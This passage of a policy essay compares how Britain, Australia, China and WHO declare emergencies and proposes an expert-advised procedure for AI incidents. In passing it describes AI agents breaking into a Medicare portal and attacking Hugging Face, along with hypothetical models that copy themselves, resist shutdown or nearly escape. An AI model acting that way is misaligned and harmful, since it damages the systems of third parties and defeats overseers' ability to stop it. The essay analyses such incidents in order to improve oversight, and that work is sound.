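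They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

A longer summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia describes the evidence. AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Even partial automation worries the directors. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes could carry over into the next generation of models. Companies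 also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what the models can do.

The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own assessments, and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

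The reported passages contain no request for Burnham to declare an emergency, call COBR or restrict a model. The letter is more an assessment than a recommendation. The danger it describes is probably too distant for Part 2, which requires an emergency to be at least about to happen. Burnham has responded with diplomacy and the new committee. He wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI safety in 2027, when Britain chairs the group.

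The letter shows that AISI can reach the Prime Minister within a day, and publication lets outsiders compare some of the advice with his response. They can't do this with CAISSI while its research stays unpublished.

But Burnham was already paying attention. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and the DWP's services were still down. The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, and he told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. A similar letter in July might have gone unread for weeks.

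AISI has also had personal routes to Downing Street. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that in May its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. Such a route is quick, but because it depends on one adviser, it can disappear when the Prime Minister changes. A written arrangement that let AISI warn the Prime Minister directly and required a named office to answer by a deadline would be more reliable. SAGE, the group that gives ministers scientific advice in emergencies, already has a recognised role alongside COBR.

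### The Australian framework and its named leads

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework sets out which minister leads on each type of hazard and which department coordinates the response. The table lists some of the main leads, each with an example of an AI incident they might handle.

| Hazard | Lead minister | Coordinating body | Possible AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident | Cyber security minister | Department of Home Affairs | An agent breaks into a government portal |
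| Disease outbreak | Health minister | Health department | A model helps someone make a pathogen |
| Energy shortage | Energy minister | Energy department | An agent disrupts the electricity supply |
| Natural disaster | Emergency management minister | National Emergency Management Agency | A faulty model sends out wrong flood warnings |

The National Emergency Management Agency also runs the National Coordination Mechanism, which brings together governments, companies and charities to solve problems during a crisis. Like COBR, it has no legal powers of its own.

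Under Australia's National Emergency Declaration Act 2020, the Governor-General, who represents the King, can declare a national emergency on the Prime Minister's advice. The harm must be nationally significant, which can include disruption to an essential service. States would normally ask for a declaration, but in some cases the Prime Minister can go ahead without them. A declaration lasts up to three months at first and makes it easier to use emergency powers in other federal laws, but it doesn't give anyone a general power to switch off an AI model.

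The home affairs minister has a more useful power under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. If the operator of a hospital, power network or other critical asset is unwilling or unable to deal with a serious incident, the minister can authorise an order telling it what to do. In a cyber incident, the minister can also have the country's signals intelligence agency intervene in the operator's systems, but the Prime Minister and the defence minister must agree first. Neither step requires a national emergency declaration.

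In December 2025 the Australian government promised in its National AI Plan to handle AI incidents within the existing framework. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors argue in The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) that this isn't enough, because AI incidents don't fit any listed hazard. The closest is a cyber incident, which the framework defines by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. A chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon breaches none of these. A model that copies itself and resists shutdown doesn't fit well either, because nobody has compromised the system.

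Grundy and Sadler want the government to list AI as its own hazard and write a crisis plan for it. The plan would specify in advance who can authorise steps such as restricting access to a model or rolling back a service. Under the plan, the government would also introduce AI developers and data centre operators to the emergency agencies before a crisis, and set up contacts abroad, especially in the United States. Grundy and Sadler also want the critical infrastructure law amended to cover companies that supply large-scale computing for AI.

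They are right that the framework has a gap, though it is narrower than they suggest. The health minister could lead on an outbreak even if a chatbot had helped cause it. A separate AI category could slow the response if officials first had to establish that AI was involved. The category would be most useful when a model is out of control but hasn't yet caused harm that another minister is responsible for handling, because nobody then has a clear duty to act.

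The cyber security minister was the obvious lead for the Medicare breach, because an agent had entered a government portal without permission, which fits the cyber category well. The problem came earlier, when OpenAI sent its warning to a general inbox. The contacts that Grundy and Sadler propose might have prevented that, but a new hazard category would not have.

In May, before the breach, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with Australia's AI Safety Institute. By early December, the Australian government did not appear to have added AI to the framework or published an AI crisis plan.

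## Finding who can declare an emergency in China

Chinese law gives officials at almost every level of government the power to warn the public and close businesses in a crisis. China's government is therefore less likely than Britain's or the United States' to lack the legal authority to act on a dangerous AI model. But junior officials tend to wait for senior ones, and the rules on AI don't fully settle which senior officials they should wait for.

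### How a response moves up

The main statute is the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024). It covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. All except public security incidents have four levels of severity: especially serious, serious, relatively serious and common.

The government of the county where an emergency happens must respond first. It has to act immediately and report to the next level up, or to a higher level if necessary. If it can't control the harm, a higher government takes over. When an emergency affects several regions, responsibility passes to the government above them, or to several such governments jointly. The State Council, China's cabinet, decides how to respond to especially serious emergencies, under the Premier's leadership. It can set up a national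 command whose orders have the same legal force as its own.

The *National Overall Emergency Response Plan* (2025) assigns responsibility for the response according to officials' initial judgement of severity. Provinces normally handle emergencies at the two highest levels, cities the third and counties the lowest. The Communist Party's Central Committee issued the plan jointly with the State Council, and Party committees share command with governments at every level. The Premier's authority under the statute therefore depends in practice on the Party's top leaders.

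Local governments can also act before an emergency begins. Under the final text of the law in *Emergency Response Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2024), governments at county level and above issue blue, yellow, orange or red warnings of foreseeable disasters, accidents and health incidents. An orange or red warning lets them evacuate people and close places at risk. Once an emergency begins, the government in charge must start a response and announce its level, expected duration and measures. It can then ban the use of equipment and suspend business activities that might spread the harm.

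The 2025 plan classifies cybersecurity incidents as accidents, so a city could probably use this power to make a local company suspend an AI agent that was attacking hospitals. American governors do not have an equally clear power to do this.

Severity, warning colour and response level are separate scales, and officials don't have to wait for one to match another. Under the plan, they should raise the response level decisively for improbable but extreme events, which would suit an AI incident that had done little visible damage so far. The plan also requires whoever started a response to end it. This makes clear who is responsible, but it also means that officials decide for themselves when to give up their extra powers.

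### Warnings and states of emergency

A state of emergency under the constitution is separate from a red warning or a top-level response, and only two bodies can decide on one. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, can do so for the whole country or for entire provinces, and the State Council can do so for parts of a province. The Emergency Response Law reserves a state of emergency for an especially serious emergency that ordinary emergency measures can't control.

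Legislators replaced martial law with the "state of emergency" in the constitution in 2004, and no Chinese government appears to have declared one since. Officials locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, without doing so. Because officials' ordinary powers are so broad, a constitutional state of emergency over an AI incident seems very unlikely. A better sign that Beijing was treating an incident as an emergency would be the creation of a national command led by a senior leader.

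### What the rules contain about AI

The 2025 plan lists AI security among the things officials should monitor. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That is a lot to infer from one item on a list that also includes the weather, traffic and unusual movements in financial markets. AI isn't one of the plan's types of emergency, and no ministry has lead responsibility for it.

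The plan does name lead agencies for some of the harms AI could cause. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates the response to network, data and information security incidents. The National Health Commission leads on health emergencies, and the Ministry of Public Security leads on serious public security incidents. An AI-driven cyberattack would go to the CAC, and an outbreak that a chatbot had helped cause would go to the health commission. A model that resisted shutdown but hadn't yet damaged anything would have no obvious lead agency, a gap similar to Australia's.

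The most detailed official guidance on AI incidents is *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (15 September 2025), from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers how companies should prepare for, monitor, respond to and recover from them. It includes AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

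MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that severity depends partly on the importance of the AI service and its data and on business losses. These criteria could underrate a near miss, since an agent that almost escaped may not have caused any losses. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guidance mainly as a way of controlling content, although it acknowledges the wider range of risks. The guidance is also voluntary and written for companies, so it can't require any official to declare an emergency.

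The CAC's rules on reporting cyber incidents are binding and have been in force since 1 November 2025. In its published answers to journalists, the CAC defines an incident as harm to networks, information systems or their data that negatively affects the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action or a software fault. This definition seems to cover an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers, but not a chatbot that gives someone instructions for making a pathogen.

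Accounts of the reporting deadlines differ. Stratfor's *China* (2025) says companies have one to four hours to tell local regulators. CADE's *China introduces strict one-hour deadline for reporting major cyber incidents* says they have one hour for serious incidents and 30 minutes for the most critical. The 30-minute deadline appears to apply to officials, who must pass reports about critical infrastructure on to Beijing. Most other companies have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. Even that is much shorter than the month or so OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach after discovering it.

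The CAC shares AI policy with other agencies, and it issued China's 2023 rules on public generative AI services jointly with six of them. The industry ministry has also been working on AI incidents. In August 2026, it and other Chinese bodies submitted a draft international guideline on managing them, *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI* (2026), to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The agencies can still cooperate, but a company could reasonably be unsure which of them would order it to suspend its model.

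### Who would own a nationwide incident

Suppose an AI agent run by a company in Hangzhou breaks into the computer systems of hospitals in six provinces. The emergency law makes the county where an emergency occurs responsible for the first response, but it isn't clear where this one has occurred. Officials near the hospitals can see the harm, but it is officials in Hangzhou who can question the engineers, and the servers may be in a seventh province.

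An incident that spans several provinces should go to the State Council, the government above all of them. But at first nobody may know that the break-ins share a cause, and each local government may treat the one at its own hospital as an ordinary computer failure. Even after someone connects them, the 2025 plan also lets the affected regions respond jointly.

The CAC could take charge instead. Under the emergency law, a central department leads where a statute or administrative regulation makes it responsible, and local governments must help. The 2025 plan gives the CAC a coordinating role, but a plan is neither a statute nor an administrative regulation, so a reluctant ministry could dispute how far that role extends. The CAC's 2017 plan for cyber incidents is more specific and reserves red warnings, and warnings that cover several provinces, for the CAC's emergency office.

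It is therefore fairly clear who would handle a nationwide cyberattack, once somebody recognises it as one. For other AI incidents, the Party's leaders would probably have to decide during the crisis who is in charge. They would also need to decide who responds on the US-China incident channel that Washington announced in September.

Until then, much would depend on officials in the company's home city. They may know the company well, but they may also have spent years promoting it as a local success, and raising an alarm that closed it down could hurt their careers. The start of the COVID-19 outbreak is the best-documented case of how Chinese local officials behave in a similar position.

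### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

Warnings reached both the city and Beijing within days. The public waited about three weeks for a clear one.

| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | A hospital reports unusual pneumonia cases to the district disease control centre | Hospital |
| 30 December | The health commission sends hospitals urgent internal notices, which leak online | City |
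| 31 December | The city announces 27 cases and no clear evidence of spread between people; national experts arrive | City and Beijing |
| 1–3 January | Officials close a seafood market linked to the cases; police reprimand people for spreading "rumours", including the doctor Li Wenliang | City |
| 7 January | Xi Jinping gives instructions on the outbreak at a meeting of the Party's top leaders, by his own later account | Beijing |
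| 11–16 January | The city's bulletins report no new cases, while the province holds its annual political meetings | City |
| 14 January | The head of the National Health Commission privately warns provincial health officials that the situation is severe | Beijing |
| 20 January | The scientist Zhong Nanshan publicly confirms spread between people; the government authorises its strictest disease controls | Beijing |
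| 23 January | Wuhan stops people leaving the city | City, after an instruction from Xi |
| 24 January | Hubei, Wuhan's province, starts a top-level response, a day after three other provinces | Province |
| 25 January | The Party's top leaders set up a central group to run the response, led by Premier Li Keqiang | Beijing |

On 27 January, the mayor of Wuhan, Zhou Xianwang, told state television that the city had not released information promptly enough. He said that, as a local official, he could disclose it only after receiving authorisation. He added that the city could be much more active after a State Council meeting on 20 January made local governments responsible for the response.

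The body that issues an order may not be the one that made the decision. Wuhan's epidemic command issued the lockdown order in the early hours of 23 January, but Beijing had made the decision. Xi later said that he had called on 22 January for strict controls on people leaving Hubei.

### Why the warning took so long

The mayor had a legal point, because the infectious disease law then in force let the national health authority publish information about an outbreak or authorise provinces to do so, but gave cities no such power. However, Wuhan had been publishing bulletins since 31 December, so it evidently had permission to release some information, and the law did not require police to reprimand doctors for warning their colleagues.

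Other scholars put more weight on officials' careers. Xueguang Zhou, a sociologist who studies the Chinese bureaucracy, has described how local officials answer mainly to the superiors who appoint and promote them. This gives them good reason to keep bad news quiet, especially during the province's main political meetings of the year. The run of bulletins with no new cases fits this explanation, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

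The evidence was also uncertain. At first, doctors had no test for the virus, and early criteria for counting a case included a link to the seafood market. Cases without that link were easy to miss, so the market looked more important than it was. On 29 January 2020, Li and colleagues concluded in the New England Journal of Medicine that the virus had been spreading between close contacts since the middle of December, but officials didn't have that analysis in the first week of January.

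Uncertainty can excuse some of the early hesitation, but it is a weaker excuse after 14 January. According to internal documents that the Associated Press later obtained, the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials that day that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003, and that clusters of cases suggested that people could be infecting one another. The public heard this six days later. A mayor's lack of authority doesn't explain those six days, because the people who had the authority knew about the danger and were still waiting.

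In February the Party replaced its leaders in Hubei and Wuhan. This punished local officials for the delay, but it may also have taught others that it is safest to refer every difficult decision to their superiors.

### What the 2024 revision changed

In April 2020, legislators planned to revise the emergency law as part of a programme to fix gaps that COVID-19 had exposed, according to NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024). The revised law took effect on 1 November 2024.

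The 2007 version of China's emergency law already banned late, false and incomplete reports, so the ban on concealing information that China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) emphasises was not new. The revision added bans on telling others to delay or falsify a report and on obstructing someone else's report. People must now also report abnormal signs that an emergency may be coming, and whoever receives the report must check it immediately or pass it to the right office. This would help an engineer who sees an AI agent behaving strangely but can't yet show that it has harmed anyone.

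The revision also narrowed the 2007 law's ban on spreading false information about an emergency. Wei's comparison shows that the first draft kept the old wording, but the second draft and the final text applied the ban only to people who spread false information intentionally. Li Wenliang had told colleagues that the patients had SARS, which was wrong but close, and he plainly meant to protect them. A doctor in his position would now have a better defence, if the police chose to apply the law that way.

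The revision does less to help a mayor who thinks he needs permission to speak. Governments must promptly publish information about emergencies, but any rules in the infectious disease law take precedence. A revised version of that law, in force since September 2025, addresses the mayor's problem more directly by requiring local disease control authorities to publish information about outbreaks in their areas.

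No such rule covers AI. The 2025 plan calls for a first press conference within 24 hours of a very serious incident. But in a national response, public communication is organised either by the national command or by the Party's propaganda department with the lead agency. A city government that discovered a nationwide AI incident might still wait for Beijing before saying anything publicly.

### Whether the plan makes China better prepared

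China has only a voluntary guide for companies and a general emergency plan that mentions AI once, so Grundy and Sadler slightly overstate things in claiming it has an AI crisis plan.

China's real advantages are its short reporting deadlines and its officials' ability to quickly find a legal power to suspend a company's activities. Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with regulators before release, so the CAC should know something about a model before an incident occurs. But these requirements apply only to public services, so a Chinese developer could have an incident like the Hugging Face attack while testing a model that no regulator had assessed.

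The assessments may also test for the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security, and that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped. They have an interest in showing that the current rules fall short, because they recommend that regulators require developers to adopt policies for dangerous capabilities. But the contents of the national standard behind the assessments support their finding. The standard's 31 risk categories cover matters such as discrimination, commercial fairness and service reliability.

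Some Chinese institutions do test for more dangerous abilities. In November 2025 a government-affiliated research institute reported on 15 code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often the models helped people without expertise produce complete attack code. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a framework with "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, but companies don't have to follow it. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication without publishing the results.

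Outsiders can't tell how much of this work would reach a decision-maker in a crisis. China's nearest counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a coalition of existing institutions with no publicly known duty to warn the State Council. The security services may have considerable expertise that they keep secret. Under the 2025 plan, emergency commands can appoint expert groups to advise them, but they don't have to publish the advice or explain why if they reject it. If the experts warned of a dangerous model and the leaders waited, as they did with COVID-19 in January 2020, the public might again learn of the warning only afterwards.

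## Giving experts the right to recommend and an official the right to declare

At the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, a committee of experts recommends whether to declare an emergency, and the Director-General decides. The International Health Regulations, a legal agreement that covers nearly every country, set out this procedure, and Directors-General have used it to declare nine emergencies since 2009. Some of those decisions went badly, so anyone copying the procedure for AI can see where it is weak.

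WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), which contains the current text, defines a *public health emergency of international concern* as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other countries through the spread of disease and might require a coordinated international response.

### Who can raise an event

Each government must assess worrying events in its territory using a decision chart attached to the regulations. The chart has four questions: is the event serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread across borders, and might other countries restrict travel or trade because of it? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the information, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline. A government that knows too little to complete the chart should still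 consult WHO.

WHO can also start from unverified reports by doctors, journalists or other countries, but it must ask the affected government to verify a report before acting on it. The government has 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the event, WHO should share its information with other governments when the risk is large enough.

Governments often fear losing trade and tourists if they report an outbreak. To reduce this risk, the regulations generally bar WHO from sharing a notification with other countries until the Director-General declares an emergency, or there is good evidence that the disease has spread abroad or that the affected country can't contain it. In theory, a government can therefore ask for help early without setting off border closures. This protection did little in Wuhan, where officials seem to have feared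 their own superiors more than the loss of trade.

### How the committee and the Director-General share the work

WHO forms an emergency committee for each event rather than having a permanent one. The Director-General keeps a roster of experts, including one named at the request of each country, and picks the members from it. The past committees WHO lists include separate ones for Zika, yellow fever and several Ebola outbreaks. Under Article 48, the Director-General must choose members for their expertise, with due regard to a fair geographic spread. The committee should also include at least one expert nominated by an affected country, though this isn't strictly required.

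The Director-General can ask the committee whether an event meets the definition of an emergency, whether an emergency has ended, and what WHO should recommend that countries do. Affected governments may present their views but can't ask for a postponement in order to do so. Under Article 49, the committee then sends its views to the Director-General, who makes the final decision. Article 12 also requires the Director-General to consider the decision chart, the scientific evidence, information from the affected countries, and the risks to health and international traffic.

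The regulations don't explain why one person decides, but there are good reasons for it. The experts are chosen for their knowledge of a particular disease, and nobody can vote them out if they get it wrong. The member states elect the Director-General, who answers to their health ministers every year. Having one person decide also prevents deadlock and denies affected countries a veto.

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers at airports. They aren't binding, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The emergency itself has no expiry date. The international emergency over polio, declared in May 2014, was still in force more than 11 years later.

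### The nine declarations

| Emergency | Committee's advice | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1 swine flu | In favour | 25 April 2009 |
| Polio | In favour | 5 May 2014 |
| Ebola in West Africa | Unanimously in favour | 8 August 2014 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | In favour | 1 February 2016 |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | Against three times, then in favour | 17 July 2019 |
| COVID-19 | Divided, then in favour a week later | 30 January 2020 |
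| Mpox | Against in June; nine to six against in July | 23 July 2022 |
| Mpox, a deadlier strain | In favour | 14 August 2024 |
| Ebola in Congo and Uganda | In favour, two days after the declaration | 17 May 2026 |

The Director-General doesn't seem to have declared any new emergency in 2025. Committees have also met about outbreaks that never became emergencies. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease first identified in Saudi Arabia, met ten times between 2013 and 2015 without recommending a declaration.

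### Secret advisers and a late meeting

In 2009, WHO kept the names of the swine flu committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure. Governments spent heavily on vaccines, but the flu turned out to be milder than many people had feared. In June 2010, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ that scientists who had helped write WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had also done paid work for drug companies. Outsiders couldn't check whether any of those scientists sat on the committee.

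WHO published the committee members' names in August 2010, after the pandemic had ended, and several members had declared ties to industry. A review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decisions, but it criticised the secrecy. Withholding the names had exposed the members to more suspicion than publishing them would have. The Director-General must now tell every country who sat on the committee and what it advised, and then make this public.

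The Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed a different weakness. WHO learned of the outbreak in Guinea in March 2014, but the Director-General, Margaret Chan, did not convene a committee until August. Its members unanimously recommended a declaration, and she made one on 8 August. By then nearly 1,000 people had died, and the final toll was more than 11,000.

Internal documents that the Associated Press later obtained show that senior officials discussed a declaration in early June and worried that it could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. The committee was not to blame for this delay, because nobody had asked for its opinion. Under the regulations, its members advise only when the Director-General asks, so a reluctant Director-General can avoid an unwelcome recommendation by not calling a meeting. The EU's scientific panel on AI can send a qualified alert without being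 asked, which avoids this problem.

### When the experts advised against it

Another Ebola outbreak began in eastern Congo in August 2018. The committee advised against a declaration in October 2018, in April 2019, and on 14 June 2019, just after the disease had reached Uganda. Preben Aavitsland, who chaired the June meeting, said there was little to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. Members feared that other countries would close their borders, which would hurt Congo's economy and obstruct the response.

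The fear was reasonable, but how other governments would react to a declaration is not part of the definition of an emergency. The members were supposed to say whether the outbreak met the definition, but their answer depended partly on whether declaring an emergency would help. They changed their advice on 17 July, after a patient travelled to Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General since 2017, could have declared the emergency at any point, but he followed the committee each time.

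Tedros, the WHO's Director-General, didn't follow the majority of his emergency committee on mpox. On 21 July 2022, nine members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. Opponents pointed out that few patients had died and that nearly all the cases were among men who have sex with men, whom a declaration might stigmatise. Supporters thought that early action could stop the virus from establishing itself in new countries. Tedros declared an emergency two days later, the first time a Director-General had done so against a committee's majority.

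The emergency lasted until May 2023, and the outbreak caused about 140 deaths among some 90,000 cases, according to TRT World's *WHO declares mpox a global health emergency*. The low death toll could mean that the declaration helped or that the nine members were right. But WHO published the vote and the arguments on both sides, so outsiders could see what Tedros had decided against.

For the first 13 years, an advisory committee in practice held a veto over declarations. Ministers may not feel free to ignore a similar committee for AI, even if the law allows them to.

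### A yes-or-no question in January 2020

The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 January 2020 and split roughly in half. Tedros asked its members to continue the next day, but they still couldn't agree. Several thought it was too early to declare an emergency when the only choices were yes and no, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. When it met again on 30 January, almost all members favoured declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so that day. In the week between the meetings, confirmed cases worldwide had risen from 581 to 7,818, though some of the increase came from better testing.

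In 2021, an independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January. It's less clear how much the lost week mattered, because many governments did little in the month after the declaration except wait to see what would happen.

The 2024 amendments added a *pandemic emergency*, which has been in force for most countries since 19 September 2025. The United States rejected the amendments. To qualify, an event must already be an international emergency, and a communicable disease must be causing it. The disease must also meet four further conditions:

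- it has spread widely within and between several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is overwhelming those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

This gives WHO a graded scale, but the new grade is above the existing one. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* describes an ordinary international emergency as WHO's second-highest level of alert. The doubtful members in January 2020 wanted a level below an emergency, and a committee in their position today would still have to choose between an emergency and nothing. The new level also makes little legal difference, since most of the amended articles give WHO the same tools at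 both levels.

### The declaration of May 2026

On 15 May 2026, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the best-known Ebola virus (WHO Africa, *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, 2026). WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency two days later, before any committee had met. He told journalists that no Director-General had done this before and that he had seen a need for urgent action (WHO, 2026).

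Article 12 seems to allow the Director-General to declare an emergency before the committee has advised him. If he and the affected governments agree that there is an emergency, he needs the committee's views only on the temporary recommendations. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee has to consider the declaration itself. But the same article also requires the Director-General to consider the committee's advice before declaring, and Tedros could not consider advice that didn't exist yet. Congo and Uganda supported him, so nobody had much reason to challenge the declaration on this ground.

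WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives Tedros's reasons for each part of the definition. There were only eight confirmed cases in Congo, with 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. However, eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and two patients with no apparent link to each other had been found in Uganda's capital within 24 hours. Tedros concluded that the outbreak was probably much larger than the figures suggested. There was also no approved vaccine or treatment. He saw uncertainty about the outbreak's size as a reason to act, whereas some committee members in January 2020 had wanted to wait because of uncertainty.

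The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the Director-General, and he issued temporary recommendations on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). He was right about the size of the outbreak. By 17 November, Congo had confirmed 11,613 cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The next day he kept the emergency in force on the committee's advice. The quick declaration didn't contain the disease, and nobody can say how much worse a slower response would have been.

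### Deciding without a committee

Under section 319 of the US Public Health Service Act, the Health Secretary can declare a public health emergency after consulting whichever public health officials he or she considers necessary. No committee has to vote, and the Secretary doesn't have to publish the advice. The Secretary must notify Congress within 48 hours. The declaration lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.

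The declaration lets the Secretary make grants, sign contracts and pay for investigations. Some of the most useful measures, such as relaxing Medicare's rules so that hospitals can treat patients in car parks, also require the President to declare an emergency or a disaster.

One might expect a Secretary without a committee to act faster than WHO. In the three cases where both declared an emergency over the same outbreak spreading around the world, the Secretary acted later:

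| Outbreak | WHO | US Health Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 25 April 2009 | 26 April 2009 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 31 January 2020 |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 4 August 2022 |

The comparison is a little unfair because the Secretary is mainly concerned with the United States, and an outbreak may threaten other countries first. Still, it suggests that committees are not the main cause of delay, since officials who don't want to declare an emergency can find reasons to wait with or without a committee.

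Section 319 works well when there is no permanent Health Secretary. The Senate hadn't yet confirmed one when swine flu arrived, so the acting Secretary, Charles Johnson, signed the declaration.

The 90-day limit has been less effective. An acting Secretary declared an emergency over opioid addiction in October 2017, and his successors kept renewing it for more than seven years. Opioids were still killing people, but a deadline doesn't force much reconsideration if the official who likes the extra powers can extend them with a signature. WHO's Director-General must at least consult a committee before extending temporary recommendations, and then publish its advice.

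### What an AI procedure could copy

A government could adopt WHO's basic division of labour without much change. Technical experts would recommend whether to declare an AI incident an emergency, and a minister would make any declaration. WHO's experience also helps with four more detailed choices.

AI incidents vary a lot, and someone who understands how an AI agent breaks into a bank may know nothing about pathogens. This favours choosing a committee for each incident from a roster of experts, as WHO does, over keeping one standing committee. But choosing members after an incident has begun takes time, and it lets the minister pick sympathetic ones. It would be better to have a standing roster with a small group on duty that could meet without waiting for the minister to ask. Everyone on the roster should publish their financial interests when they join, because many AI experts have worked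 for the leading developers or own shares in them.

The experts' recommendation should probably be advisory rather than binding. An AI emergency could involve shutting down services that hospitals rely on, and voters should be able to punish whoever makes that decision. A minister who feels unable to overrule the experts isn't really making it. Publishing the experts' vote, as WHO did with mpox, makes it harder for a minister to ignore them quietly and easier to overrule them openly.

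*Published or secret reasons.* WHO's May 2026 statement on Ebola is a good template because it compares the evidence with each part of the definition of an emergency and identifies what was still unknown. A government couldn't publish everything about an AI incident, since a description of how an agent broke into a power company might help someone repeat it. It could still publish the experts' names, their vote and their main reasons within a day or two.

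The experts should be able to give a graded answer rather than only a yes or no, with at least one level below an emergency. That level would suit near misses and incidents whose cause is still unclear. The government might then require the developer to preserve its records and answer questions, without shutting anything down. But a committee under pressure may choose the middle level because it offends the fewest people. Requiring the experts to raise or withdraw the alert within a set time would help.

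Governments could also let the official declare an emergency before consulting the experts, as WHO Director-General Tedros did in May 2026, when he consulted them two days later. This would help when an incident is short. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and a similar attack might end before a committee could meet. But Tedros had the agreement of the two affected governments and the results of laboratory tests, and a minister dealing with an AI incident may have neither.

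### When the company owns the evidence

WHO depends on governments that may want to hide an outbreak, much as an AI regulator depends on companies that may want to hide an incident. But viruses cross borders, and scientists in other countries can study samples from their own patients and publish evidence that the first government would rather keep quiet. When infected people travelled to Kampala, for example, Ugandan doctors could test them without Congo's permission.

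An unreleased AI model may exist only on its developer's computers, so a committee would have to ask the developer what the model was trying to do and whether it was attacking anyone else. Even honest engineers might fail to send important records because they didn't recognize them as relevant.

This makes several parts of WHO's procedure hard to copy. Under WHO's rules, the committee should include an expert nominated by an affected country, which seems fair when that country's people are falling ill. If a government applied this rule to developers, a company could have its own nominee on the committee judging its product. It would be better to let the company present its evidence and then leave. The government should certainly keep the rule that the affected party can't postpone the meeting, because a company's lawyers will almost always want more time.

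A government also should not copy the rule that gives the Director-General and an affected country 48 hours to reach agreement. Two days of argument with OpenAI would have lasted for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

The verification rule is more promising. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, a government with a similar rule could have asked every major developer whether its agents were involved and demanded an answer within 24 hours. OpenAI reached its conclusion four days later, and a direct question might have prompted it to investigate sooner. But it could also have truthfully replied that it didn't know. If a government is unhelpful, WHO can warn other countries, which can then look for cases themselves. Other governments could do much less with a warning about an AI model they can't examine.

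The experts would therefore need the power, which WHO's committees lack, to demand a developer's logs and test the model themselves. They would also need a rule for cases where the developer refuses or stalls. The rule could let them assume that the missing evidence would have supported declaring an emergency. That would give the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but it could also cause a false alarm when the logs are merely badly organised. So it would be safer to use the assumption to justify an inspection or a short suspension of the model than a long shutdown.

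WHO's approach fits best when a developer has published its model's weights, because independent researchers can then run the model and check one another's results, as laboratories do with a virus. They may still lack the logs of the incident, since whoever was running the model would hold them. The approach fits worst for a company's newest internal model, which outsiders can't test. That model may be the one the committee most needs to understand.

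## Separating technical advice from political decision

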